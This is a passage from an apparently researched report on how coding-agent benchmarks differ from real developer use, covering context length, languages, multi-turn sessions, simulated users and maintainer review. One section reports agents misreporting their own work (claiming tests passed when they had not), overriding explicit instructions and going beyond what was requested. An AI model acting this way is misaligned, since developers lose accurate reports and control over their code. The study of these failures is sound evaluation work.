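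| Model | File only | With highlighted code | With highlighted code and cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini | 60.0 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 56.5 | 53.9 | 53.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 54.6 | 56.5 | 58.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6 | 53.0 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 51.5 | 54.3 | 52.8 |

Highlighted code helped five of the seven models, by at most 3.5 points, and hurt the other two. Adding the cursor position then helped two, made no difference to one and hurt four. Chi and colleagues report that context changed success rates by up to 11%. That largest change was a drop, with GLM-4.6 solving 63 fewer problems when the cursor position was added. The prompt gave the position as a line and column number, which a model can use only by counting through the file, so it may have distracted the models more than it helped them.

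Most of the other changes are too small to trust. The 540 problems are 109 originals and their translations into other languages, so a gain of 3.5 points, or 19 problems, could come from as few as four originals and their translations. GLM-4.6's drop is harder to attribute to chance.

Claude Sonnet 4 ranked first in all three versions, so a developer looking only for the best of the seven models would have chosen it each time. The order of the other six was much less stable. GLM-4.6 tied for second when the prompt included highlighted code and came last when it also included the cursor. The rank correlation between the file-only version and the version with both clues is 0.54. Some of that reshuffling is noise, since the six models below Claude started within nine points of one another.

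### How much agents read

In both of these studies, the editor selected the code given to the model. A coding agent selects its own, for example by searching the project for a function's name and opening the files that contain it. In SWE-chat, the public collection of sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that edits to existing files made up 14.0% of the agents' 2 million actions, file reads 14.7%, and text searches 7.7%. Shell commands, which agents also use to list and read files, made up more than 45%.

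Agents can search a codebase, so they can work on projects far larger than a model's context. SWE-bench codebases are already large, averaging 438,000 lines, or several million tokens. Many real projects are probably smaller, since about two thirds of the repositories in *Programming by Chat* have only one contributor. Codebase size alone therefore gives little reason to think that issue-derived benchmarks are easier than real work.

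Real sessions differ from benchmarks more in how much text builds up. Whatever an agent reads stays in the conversation, and the model receives the whole conversation again at each step. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) published records of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers, including the researchers, used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. In the median Claude Code step, the model reread about 126,000 tokens, received 857 new ones and wrote 252. The figures for Codex were about 116,000, 886 and 184.

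Benchmark runs involve much shorter contexts than real use. Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, examined runs of six 2026 models on SWE-bench Verified and found a median of 16,000 tokens per call to the model. They calculated 136,000 for the TraceLab sessions, and Zhu and colleagues' own figures come to about 120,000. By either count, the typical call in real use had at least seven times as much context as in the benchmark.

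Other records show long contexts in real use. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *TokTier*, collected ten months of calls from six other users and found medians of 86,000 tokens for Codex and 123,000 for Claude Code. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that the ratio of text read to text written was about 21 times higher for Claude Code users than in chatbot use. *State of AI* (2026) reports lower figures, with programming requests routinely exceeding 20,000 input tokens in 2025 traffic through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. That traffic is older and includes simple questions as well as agents' calls. The higher figures come from small groups, and Zhu and colleagues describe their sessions as research work, so other developers may have shorter conversations.

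Counting by call also gives long sessions most of the weight. The median TraceLab session has one request and about 16 model calls, fewer than the median of 42 calls in the SWE-bench runs. The average session has nine requests, and one in a hundred has 137 or more. A developer who opens a new session for each small job therefore works in conditions much closer to a benchmark's than the 120,000-token figure suggests. Even so, real sessions started with a median of 19,000 tokens, more than in the median SWE-bench call, probably because the commercial products load long instructions and tool descriptions before any work begins. The SWE-bench runs used mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler harness.

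Harder benchmarks may close part of the gap. Zhang and Cao also looked at 610 successful Codex runs on SWE-Bench Pro, in which the median call added 3,800 characters to the conversation, compared with 1,400 in their users' sessions. But each benchmark task still starts with an empty conversation. Zhu and colleagues point out that such a task corresponds to one request among many in a real project, so it leaves out the context that builds up across requests.

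In a long conversation, the model has to find the relevant details among old search results and error messages, and ignore earlier versions of files that it has since changed. When the conversation gets close to the model's context limit, the tool replaces most of it with a summary, which can leave out something the developer said hours before. Tools summarized the conversation at least once in 9.7% of TraceLab sessions (18.4% with Codex and 4.5% with Claude Code). A SWE-bench run that ends at 40,000 tokens doesn't reach the limit, so its result doesn't measure how well an agent continues from a summary.

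Context length also affects speed, though not equally for the two products. Codex's median speed fell from about 43 tokens per second with contexts of 12,000 to 23,000 tokens to about 29 with contexts near 185,000. Claude Code stayed at 50 or more across most of its range of context lengths. The sessions used 23 different models, and speed also depends on how busy a company's servers are, so these figures measure the services more than the models.

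These usage studies don't show whether long contexts change which agent does the best work. None measured the quality of the results at different lengths, since most aimed to make models cheaper or faster to run. The only comparison of preferences by length, from Copilot Arena, stopped at files of 8,000 tokens, half the context of a typical SWE-bench call. A better test would give several models the same task twice, once in a new session and once after 100,000 tokens of earlier work on the same project. If every model's performance dropped by about the same amount, short-context benchmarks would still rank them correctly.

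### Private codebases

A model may need less context for a public project because popular open-source libraries appear many times in training data, along with their documentation and discussions about them. A model that has learned how SymPy is organised can predict where a bug is likely to be. A company's private code isn't in the training data, so the model has to rely on what is in its context.

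SWE-Bench Pro's results on startups' private code are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nearly tied on the public tasks, but both did far worse on the 276 private ones. Claude Sonnet 4 solved about 25 of these and GPT-5 about 43. That gap of 6.6 percentage points has a standard error of about 2.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though the varying limits on steps and cost may have contributed. The result is a reason to distrust a narrow lead on public repositories, but it comes from one pair of models from 2025.

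The results also don't show that familiarity with the public code caused the drop. The private tasks may have been harder, or the startups' code may have been less well documented. Deng and colleagues also chose public repositories whose licences discourage companies from training on them. If the licences had that effect, the models had been trained on little of the public code either, and something else must explain most of the drop.

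Usage records add little evidence about private code. Copilot Arena and EDIT-Bench drew on whatever files their users had open, which must have included some private code, but neither reports separate results for it. SWE-chat covers only public repositories. Baumann and colleagues say that agents might do worse on a company's undocumented old code, or better on internal libraries with a clear structure.

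## Programming languages and natural languages

HumanEval, LiveCodeBench, BigCodeBench and the original SWE-bench all test Python code with English instructions. Chi and colleagues found that Copilot Arena's users worked in 103 programming languages (counted by file extension) and 24 natural languages. A developer who writes PHP, or who types requests in Russian, needs to know whether models do worse on such work than their scores suggest, and whether a different model would be the better choice.

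### Which languages developers use

Python accounted for 43% of the raw requests behind EDIT-Bench, JavaScript and TypeScript for 21%, PHP for 18% and HTML for 7%. Chi and colleagues wrote tests only for Python and JavaScript. They judged 370 Python files and 100 JavaScript files interesting enough to use, but got working tests for only 104 of the Python files and 9 of the JavaScript files. (These add up to 113, but they give the total as 109.) They note that test environments are especially complicated to set up for languages like JavaScript. A benchmark can thus be almost entirely in Python even when its builders start from a mixed sample.

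Baumann and colleagues found that the agents in SWE-chat also worked on files in many languages. The mix can be very different inside a single company. Hack has the largest share of tasks in Meta's Harvest benchmark, followed by Python, C++ and Kotlin. Meta developed Hack, a relative of PHP, and few others use it.

The gap in language coverage is smaller than a count of languages suggests, because a few languages account for most of the work. Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and PHP made up 82% of EDIT-Bench's raw data, and newer benchmarks together cover all four. SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. Hack and most of the other languages in Copilot Arena appear in neither benchmark.

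### Scores outside Python

Models don't always do worse outside Python. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models with the same harness on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual and 50 Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The models' average success rate ranged from 52.8% in Go to 78.2% in Rust, with Python near the middle at 68.4%. Every model did worst in Go, and none did best in Python.

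Other benchmarks put the languages in a different order. *RepoLaunch* (2026) includes results for GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench-Live/MultiLang, another set of repository issues. In *LoLBench* (2026), 28 agents attempted long development tasks in large software systems. In *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) removed logging statements (the lines that record what a program is doing) from existing functions and asked seven models to put them back. The table shows scores in percent. These are averages, except in the *RepoLaunch* column, which is for GPT-5.5 alone. A dash means the source gives no comparable score.

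| Language | Issues resolved (Zheng and colleagues) | Issues resolved (*RepoLaunch*) | Fail-to-pass tests passed (*LoLBench*) | Logging score (Zhong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 78.2 | 28.1 | 46.3 | – |
| Java | 75.0 | 50.0 | 6.0 | 56.3 |
| C and C++ | 70.1 | 34.8 | 48.5 | 41.6 (C++ only) |
| Python | 68.4 | – | 31.7 | 45.4 |
| PHP | 68.3 | – | – | – |
| JavaScript and TypeScript | 66.6 | 47.5 | 21.7 (TypeScript only) | 38.3 (JavaScript only) |
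| Ruby | 64.7 | – | – | – |
| Go | 52.8 | 34.7 | 13.5 | 53.9 |
| C# | – | 44.9 | – | 49.5 |

Java has the highest score in two columns, the second highest in one and the lowest in the other. Models' knowledge of Java can't explain such different results, so much of the variation must come from the tasks and how researchers scored them. According to *Intern-S2-Preview*, SWE-bench Multilingual takes its tasks from 42 repositories, or fewer than five per language, so its low Go scores may mean only that a few Go projects are difficult. In *SWE-Trail* (2026), three versions of another agent also did worst in Go, solving 34% to 37% of the tasks compared with 71% to 75% in Rust. But they attempted the same 42 Go tasks, so the result adds little evidence.

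*SWE-Bench++* (2025), which used roughly 100 to 280 tasks per language, gives somewhat better evidence that Go is hard for models. Models generally did better in Python and Java than in Go and C++.

Whether agents do best in Python can also depend on the scoring rule. The best agent in *LoLBench* fully solved 32.0% of the Python tasks. The best rates in Java, Go, Rust and C/C++ were between 11.1% and 14.3%, and no agent fully solved any TypeScript task. Yet the agents passed a larger share of the fail-to-pass tests in C/C++ and Rust than in Python, so Python trails those languages when partial progress counts.

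Python has a clearer advantage when the task is to write a test that reproduces a reported bug. In *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), Python was the only language with an above-average success rate in all 12 combinations of model and method. According to the study, Python-only results may be too optimistic for this kind of work.

There is much less evidence about rare and in-house languages. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of Harvest's tasks, so they can do useful work in a codebase where Hack is the most common language. But Jha and colleagues report only overall solve rates, which don't show whether the models did worse in Hack than in Python. Some tasks also involved following an existing example in the code, which probably requires less knowledge of the language than writing something new.

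### Whether language changes the order of models

Copilot Arena's votes suggest that programming language has little effect on how models rank. Chi and colleagues compared win rates on Python files with those on all other files, and the difference exceeded their 16.6-point threshold in only three of the 45 model pairs, the fewest for any of the four features they tested. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, one of the smaller models, had a lower win rate outside Python in two of those three pairs.

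Their explanation is that programming languages are alike enough for skill in one to carry over to another. A loop or a sorted list works in much the same way in Python and JavaScript, though the code looks different. *SWE-Trail* offers some support for this. Its training material came from 300 issues, of which nearly a third were in Python and only three were in C. Yet the agent's largest gain over a comparison version was in C, where it scored 68.9%, against 56.7% for the comparison version. This is weak evidence, because there were only 30 C tasks and the gain amounts to fewer than four extra solutions.

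The Copilot Arena test could easily have missed an effect in a rare language because it grouped all non-Python code together. A language with 5% of the non-Python votes can move the combined win rate by at most five points, even if it completely reverses users' preference between two models. A language would need at least 16.6% of those votes to push a pair of models past the threshold by itself. If the votes had the same mix as EDIT-Bench's raw data, only PHP and JavaScript and TypeScript combined would be common enough. Each of the other hundred or so languages could have had a different best model without a visible effect in the combined result.

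The comparison with the other three features is also uneven. The Python and non-Python groups were probably much larger than the groups Chi and colleagues used for task type, and win rates in larger groups vary less by chance. If 43% of the votes were on Python code, as in EDIT-Bench's data, and every pair had the same number of votes, chance alone would push fewer than one pair past the threshold for language and four or five for task type. So part of the difference between 6.7% for language and 31.1% for task type is probably noise in the task results.

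Newer models show a similar pattern on repository issues. In Zheng and colleagues' results, the 11 models' rankings on the 50 Python tasks and on the 300 other tasks have a rank correlation of 0.94. The top two models swap places, but by margins too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 41 of the Python tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 39, while on the other tasks GPT-5.5 solved 234 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 229.

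Splitting the 300 tasks by language changes the models' ranking more, though many of the changes reflect tiny differences. MiMo-v2.6-flash, a cheaper model, ranked first in Go by solving 27 of the 42 tasks, one more than each of the next two models. Some gaps between models vary a lot by language. Qwen 3.6-flash and Claude Opus 4.7 each solved 30 of the 44 Ruby tasks, but Qwen solved only 21 of the 43 JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, while Claude solved 35. Some contrasts like this will appear by chance among 11 models and eight language groups, but a JavaScript developer would still have good reason to prefer Claude to Qwen.

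Models with similar overall scores change rank between languages more often. Among four older models in *RepoLaunch*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall success rate (28.4%) and DeepSeek-V3.1 the lowest (22.7%). In Java, DeepSeek was first at 27.4% and Claude last at 16.1%. These percentages fit a set of 62 Java tasks, so the gap would be seven tasks, which could be due to chance.

Such exceptions can depend on the harness, as a newer pair of models in the same study shows. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro overall with both the SWE-agent and OpenHands harnesses. DeepSeek led in Rust and trailed in Go with SWE-agent, but the reverse happened with OpenHands. If DeepSeek were simply better at Rust, it should have led in that language with both harnesses.

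Zhong and colleagues tested most directly whether model rankings carry over between programming languages, though only for the narrow task of adding logging statements. They ranked seven models separately in Java, Python, Go, C++, JavaScript and C#. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 second in all six. The rank correlation between pairs of languages averaged 0.912.

That coefficient overstates how much a ranking in one language helps a developer using another choose among the other five models. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 took third to fifth place in every language, but in different orders. GPT-5.4, for example, was third in Python and fifth in Java. If the top two and bottom two models kept the same places and the middle three were in random order in each language, the expected correlation would be 0.93. A Python ranking could therefore identify the best two models for a Java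 developer but help little in choosing among the next three.

Zhong and colleagues also collected 744 more realistic cases, in which a developer had added a logging statement while changing existing code. On these, Gemini and Claude no longer held the top two places in every language.

### Instructions in languages other than English

English was the most common natural language in Copilot Arena, but Chi and colleagues estimated its share at only 36%, which is probably too low. Copilot Arena's autocomplete needs no typed request, so they ran a language detector on each line of the user's file and chose the language it found in the most lines. Code contains few ordinary sentences, and a variable name or an abbreviation can look like a word in another language.

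Baumann and colleagues had this problem when they used the same detector family on the requests in SWE-chat. They checked 2,000 doubtful classifications by hand and found that most errors came from English instructions mixed with code. After correction, most of the requests were in English. Most EDIT-Bench users also wrote their instructions in English. Neither group is representative, but both records measure what people typed, unlike the Copilot Arena figure.

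EDIT-Bench is unusual in including natural languages other than English. Its 109 core problems came from users writing in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and a fifth language, which Chi and colleagues call Polish in one place and Portuguese in others. They then used GPT-4o to translate the comments in each problem so that all five languages would be equally common, which brought the total to 540. English therefore accounts for about a fifth of the problems, far less than its share of real requests.

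Translated problems help measure the effect of language alone because the code and tests stay the same. Suppose a model solves eight problems only in English and four only in Russian, and gets the same result in both languages on the rest. Only those 12 problems provide evidence about the effect of language. If language had no effect, each would be equally likely to be the one solved only in English or only in Russian, and a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur about 39% of the time. A difference of four problems would therefore be weak evidence that the model is worse in Russian. The effect of language would be even harder to detect with separately written English and Russian problems, since one set might be more difficult.

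But translations can't show how Russian-speaking developers normally ask for help. They may mix English technical terms into a Russian sentence, leave out different details or work on different kinds of software. GPT-4o's translations keep the original developer's task and most of the original phrasing, and add no new programming problems.

There is little evidence on whether the language of a request changes how models rank. The four features Chi and colleagues tested in Copilot Arena did not include natural language, and EDIT-Bench's main ranking gives each model one score across all five natural languages. Ranking EDIT-Bench's 40 models separately in each language would answer part of the question using existing runs.

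## Short instructions and conversations of many turns

People who file an issue are asking other programmers for help, so they have to explain the problem fully. The issues in SWE-bench average 195 words. A developer can write much less to an assistant, because the assistant can read the project and the developer can add details in the next message. Benchmarks with complete instructions therefore don't test whether an assistant can work out what a short request means, or adjust when the developer adds requirements or objects to the result.

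### What developers type

Slinko and colleagues report that the first message in a JetBrains session averaged 30.7 words and later messages averaged 16 to 19. Some developers paste in an error trace and add nothing. One EDIT-Bench user typed only "remove", leaving the assistant to infer the rest from the open file.

A short request can be enough if the missing details are in the code. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a brief description of a SWE-Bench Pro task in place of the full statement. The task was to change how Open Library, an online book catalogue, matches imported authors to its existing records. GPT-5.5 explored the code and wrote a plan that scored 96 out of 100 for covering the points in the full statement. Gemini 3.5 Flash's plan scored 19 and missed several rules for merging records and handling conflicts. The full statement would have given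 both models those rules, so the short request separated them more than the usual version of the task would. However, this is only one pair of plans, and a language model scored them.

### Requirements that arrive during the session

In one SWE-chat session that Raghavendra and colleagues reproduce, a developer began by saying they wanted to reorganise a database and asking for a single table, for token usage. Once the assistant had made it, the developer asked for a table of file paths, then one for links to sessions, then one for the main record. The developer next explained how the tables should refer to one another, and later asked for every nested field to have its own table. A good issue report would have described the finished structure at the start, but this developer may not have worked it out by then.

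Developers often specify larger pieces of work over many turns. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two benchmarks built from recorded sessions, a public one called CropChat and one from a company's records. Across the two, 87.6% of tasks relied on requirements that developers added, clarified or revised after the first message, and about 14% spanned more than one session. The benchmarks don't test how agents cope with requirements that arrive gradually, because Lu and colleagues merge all of a task's requirements into one complete statement before an agent sees it.

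In JetBrains' records, by contrast, half of the sessions (50.9%) contained a single user message, and only a third had three or more. Part of the difference comes from selection. Lu and colleagues kept only work that ended in a commit and changed between 100 and 5,000 lines of code, while JetBrains' sessions include quick questions and small jobs.

A benchmark that sends one message per task therefore has the same form as about half of JetBrains' sessions. However, the third of sessions with at least three messages must account for about 70% of all messages, since there were about 14,000 messages in 4,782 sessions. A one-message session is not necessarily a success, since the developer may have given up or started again in a new session.

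### Corrections and interruptions

Developers use many of their later messages to complain. Baumann and colleagues sorted the messages in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions into those where the developer moves the work forward and those where the developer pushes back by correcting the assistant, rejecting its work or reporting that the result is broken. Developers pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the assistant while it was working in another 4.5%. One developer asked Claude Code to update a README file, stopped it when it started running installation commands, and sent the same request again. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

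These figures don't mean that the assistant failed half the time, because Baumann and colleagues' definition of a correction includes cases where the developer changes the requirements partway through. The labels are also uncertain. On 100 test messages, the model's labels matched people's 79 times on whether a message was pushback. If all the errors were messages wrongly labeled as pushback, the true pushback rate would be about 25%, and if all were pushback that the model missed, it would be about 67%. If the model mislabeled the same share of each kind of message, the true rate would be about 43%, close to the reported one.

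Baumann and colleagues also labelled how the developer behaved in each session. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal throughout and gives precise technical corrections. "Vague requesters" state a broad aim and leave the decisions to the assistant. "Mind changers" replace the goal. They appeared in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code and 8.0% of the other sessions. Vague requesters may do best with a model that makes sensible choices alone, and nitpickers with one that follows exact instructions, so the two groups could reasonably prefer different models.

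Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions from public repositories, including an earlier release of SWE-chat, for cases where a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. A language model picked out possible cases and then checked each against the conversation, which removed nearly half of them. People reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 cases and judged 93% of the 200 to be genuine. The table gives the seven main categories. The shares add up to more than 100% because one case can belong to several categories.

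| What went wrong | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Agent misread the request | 27.0% | Built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Agent misreported its own work | 22.6% | Said that tests had succeeded when they had not |
| Faulty code | 17.8% | Broke a feature that had worked before |
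| Wrong diagnosis | 11.6% | Blamed the cache for a build failure in particular files |
| Agent went beyond the request | 10.2% | Took a question as permission to change the code |
| Faulty commands | 2.9% | Used an incorrect file path |

Benchmark tests are best at catching faulty code, which played a part in fewer than one in five cases. The true share is probably higher, because developers who fix small bugs themselves may leave no complaint in the log. Tests can also catch some misread requests, because the resulting program does the wrong thing. They are much less likely to catch an agent that ignores a rule about how to work, such as a requirement to ask for approval before marking a task as done.

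Tang and colleagues attributed 15.4% of the cases to an unclear or incomplete instruction and 36.5% to an agent's failure to follow a clear one. A benchmark that only made its instructions vaguer would therefore miss a common source of complaints. However, the causes are harder to judge than the categories in the table, and the model's labels for the causes matched the experts' labels only 72% of the time.

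The number of cases per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. The share of cases in which the assistant broke instructions or reported inaccurately grew, while the share involving faulty code shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that this shift may reflect how companies train models, because working code is easier to reward than obedience or honest reporting. If so, the skills that benchmarks measure have been improving faster than some other skills that developers need.

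Tang and colleagues found about one problem per 20 user messages in command-line sessions, far fewer than the SWE-chat pushback rate suggests. They required clear evidence in the log and counted each problem once, even if the developer complained several times. Neither study can show whether some models cause more of these problems than others, because Claude models wrote 94.9% of the SWE-chat responses whose model is known, and the other logs in Tang and colleagues' sample don't record the model.

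### Splitting an issue into three messages

To find out whether late requirements change a ranking, researchers need to give several models the same tasks in both forms. Slinko and colleagues did this with SWE-Bench Pro. Their method, SWE-TaskFlow, keeps the code and the final tests the same and changes only the messages the agent receives.

A language model first divides each issue into three messages. The model must keep every requirement, add none, copy technical details word for word, and make sure the agent can act on each message before seeing the next. Of the 731 public tasks, 700 passed these and other checks.

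The second step adds as many as three questions about how the repository works. Each question has a hidden reference answer, and a script has to find evidence for that answer in a clean copy of the code. The questions can come before, between or after the three coding messages. The agent answers in text, and a language model compares its answer with the reference.

A program then chooses how many questions to include and where to put them, so that the benchmark resembles JetBrains' longer sessions as closely as possible. Slinko and colleagues measure the resemblance with an alignment score:

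score = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

S_L compares the number of messages per session, S_T the types of request, and S_R how often one type of request follows another. Each S is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If a category has share p in the real sessions and q in the benchmark, and m is the average of p and q, then

divergence = ½ × sum of p log₂(p/m) + ½ × sum of q log₂(q/m)

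The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no categories in common. If half of real sessions are short and half are long, while every benchmark session is short, the averages are 0.75 for short and 0.25 for long. The first sum is 0.21 and the second is 0.42, so the divergence is about 0.31 and S is 0.69.

Because the score multiplies the three parts, a benchmark that gets zero on one of them scores zero overall. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks score zero because they have one message each, while the target sessions all have at least three. After splitting, the three parts are 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582, which gives a score of 59.6. The added questions raise it to 77.8. A high score means that the messages match JetBrains' sessions in number, type and order, but it doesn't measure whether they are as short or as vague as real ones.

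Slinko and colleagues ran four models three times on all 700 tasks in each form. Splitting the issues roughly doubled the cost but had no consistent effect on success rates, and most of the changes were about as large as the differences between repeated runs. Adding the questions didn't consistently change the models' ranking either. Three of the four models came from OpenAI, so a wider selection might have given a different result.

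This evidence is only about when the agent receives requirements. By the end, the agent has every detail of the original issue, and nobody has changed their mind or reacted to its work. *Saving SWE-bench*, a benchmark by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang that Slinko and colleagues cite, instead rewords the issue to be less specific but still presents it in one message.

### Simulated users

Messages written in advance can't be adapted to what an agent does, so several benchmarks from 2026 use a second language model to play the developer. Of these, SWE-INTERACT allows the most direct comparison with ordinary benchmarks, because Raghavendra and colleagues ran the same 75 tasks with the simulated developer and in the ordinary format, and marked both by the same criteria. They took 25 tasks each from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and the refactoring part of SWE Atlas.

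In the interactive version, the simulated developer knows the full task but opens with a brief request. The agent proposes a plan, writes some code and asks for a review. The simulated developer can search and read the agent's files before it replies with a correction or another requirement. The exchange ends when the simulated developer has described the whole task or the agent submits its work. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled the simulated developer's behaviour on SWE-chat's expert nitpickers. They ran the tasks once with Claude Opus 4.7 playing the developer and once with GPT-5.5. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent solved.

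| Agent's model | Full instructions | Simulated developer, average | Opus 4.7 as developer | GPT-5.5 as developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3 | 17.3 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3 | 18.7 | 20.0 | 17.6 |

The two best models solved about half as many tasks when working with a simulated developer as when given full instructions. Sonnet 4.6 lost less than three points and moved from fifth place to third. The rank correlation between the two sets of results is 0.7. Sonnet's third place is uncertain, however, because it solved 28 tasks in 150 attempts and Gemini solved 26.

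The evidence that the gaps between models changed is stronger than the evidence that their order did. Opus 4.8 led Sonnet 4.6 by 29 points with full instructions but by only 8 with a simulated developer. Someone who relied on the scores with full instructions would still have picked one of the best two models, but would have expected a much larger advantage than it had with the simulated developer.

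Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the reasons for 287 failed attempts. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third. About 12% were the benchmark's fault, because the simulated developer had never mentioned a requirement that the agent needed. Kimi K2.6, by contrast, usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the simulated developer had given the remaining requirements.

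*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated developer more closely on a real one. Each of its 109 tasks comes from a recorded session, and the simulator receives an analysis of what the original developer wanted and when they stepped in. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator can ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement or ask the agent to check something, but by default it stays silent.

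This lets Wu and colleagues count the corrections each model needs, with a hint counted as a fifth of a correction. Across the seven models, those that solved more tasks generally needed fewer corrections (a correlation of −0.92). Claude Opus 4.8 did best on both measures, solving 63% of tasks and needing 1.38 corrections per task, and MiniMax-2.7 did worst, at 40% and 2.17.

The models at the two ends account for much of that correlation. The four ranked second to fifth solved 52% to 58% of the tasks and needed 1.53 to 1.59 corrections, and the two more successful models needed slightly more corrections than the other two. When models are this close, a higher success rate doesn't reliably mean less correcting for the developer. Wu and colleagues don't report results for the same tasks with complete instructions, so their study can't show whether conversation changes the models' ranking.

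The type of user can affect the result more than the choice of model. In *SWE-Journey*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on 30 long tasks with four types of simulated user. On average, the finished code passed 78.5% of the tests for new functions when the user was a software architect, 35.6% with a new developer, 30.5% with a product manager and 23.0% with someone who could not code. The gap of more than 55 percentage points between the highest and lowest of these averages was larger than the gap between the best and worst models, which was about 22 points when averaged over the four types of user.

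Deng and colleagues also gave eleven of the models all the requirements at once. Every model did worse this way than with the simulated architect but better than with any of the other three users. A conversation can therefore produce better results than complete instructions if the user knows enough to guide the work.

Asking more questions did not reliably lead to better results. Claude Opus 5 asked for input in 55% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 19%, yet their code passed almost the same share of the tests (52.2% and 51.5%). Another model, Hy3, asked nearly as often as Claude Opus 5, and its code passed 38.7%.

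### How far to trust the simulators

Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of conversations, one with a real developer and one with their simulated developer, and asked which was real. In 312 judgments, the four picked the simulated one 46% of the time, which is too close to half to show that they could tell the difference.

A simulated conversation can look real and still omit much of what the original developer asked for. By Wu and colleagues' measure, which gives some requests more weight than others, the simulator conveyed between 71% and 74% of the original requests. The figure was similar for all seven models, so the omissions probably did not favour any of them by much, but every model faced a somewhat different task from the one in the original session.

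Simulated users can also have information that real ones lack. In SWE-INTERACT, the simulated developer has a complete list of requirements from the start, while real developers often work out what they want as they see results. In SWE-Journey, the simulated architect can run the tests that will decide the score. A separate model rejects messages that reveal hidden information, but the architect could still use a failed test to give unusually good advice, so real architects might not get such strong results.

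Both the simulator's instructions and the model behind it can affect which assistant ranks first. With the nitpicker, GPT-5.5 led by two tasks when Opus 4.7 played the developer, and Opus 4.8 led by five when GPT-5.5 played the developer. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a neutral user, which gave requirements more readily than the nitpicker, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tied for first at 29.3%. The same two models took the top two places with all three simulators.

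The simulated developers in SWE-INTERACT and SWE-Together cannot edit the code, but real developers often do. In a third of SWE-chat sessions, the developer and the agent each wrote part of the committed code. *SWE-Touch* (2026) changed the code while the agent was working on it, which lowered success rates by up to 16.5 points. The edit caused the drop, not the message that came with it. An agent that works as if its files were unchanged could do well on an ordinary benchmark and still frustrate a developer who makes small fixes by hand.

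An agent's success at tasks may not show how pleasant it is to work with. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) rated conversations for how natural and coherent they were, and these ratings did not fully match the agents' success at the tasks.

Benchmark builders can avoid simulators by reusing what real developers wrote. *VibeSWEBench* takes sessions in which an agent went wrong and turns them into separate tasks with one message each, keeping the developer's correction. Every model gets the same human feedback, and no simulator can distort the result. But each model has to repair another agent's mistake, so the test can't show how often the model would have made that mistake itself.

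## What a benchmark score counts as success

The tests behind a benchmark score check only what the code does when it runs. They don't check whether another programmer could read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, or whether it meets a requirement nobody wrote a test for.

### Code that passes the tests but fails a review

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four project maintainers to review agents' patches (proposed code changes) as if they were ordinary pull requests. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches that five models from 2024 and 2025 had written for those projects' 95 tasks.

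METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for any rejection. They could not run the project's automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, though a real project might not overlook them.

As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 of the human-written changes that had resolved these issues. They accepted 68%, even though the projects had merged all of them. On average they rated the human changes 90% of the way to ready to merge, so many of the rejections were probably over details that maintainers disagree about. METR treated 68% as the highest rate a model could be expected to reach and divided each model's acceptance rate by it.

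Of every 100 attempts by the five models, about 57 passed the tests and the maintainers would have accepted about 22. Dividing 22 by 0.68 to allow for how strict the maintainers were with human work gives about 32. That is 25 points below the test score, or 24.2 by METR's more exact figure. By this measure, the maintainers would not have merged almost half of the patches that passed the tests.

The control group is small, and METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty this causes. With 47 changes, the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The gap would be between about 17 and 30 points across that range, so its existence doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

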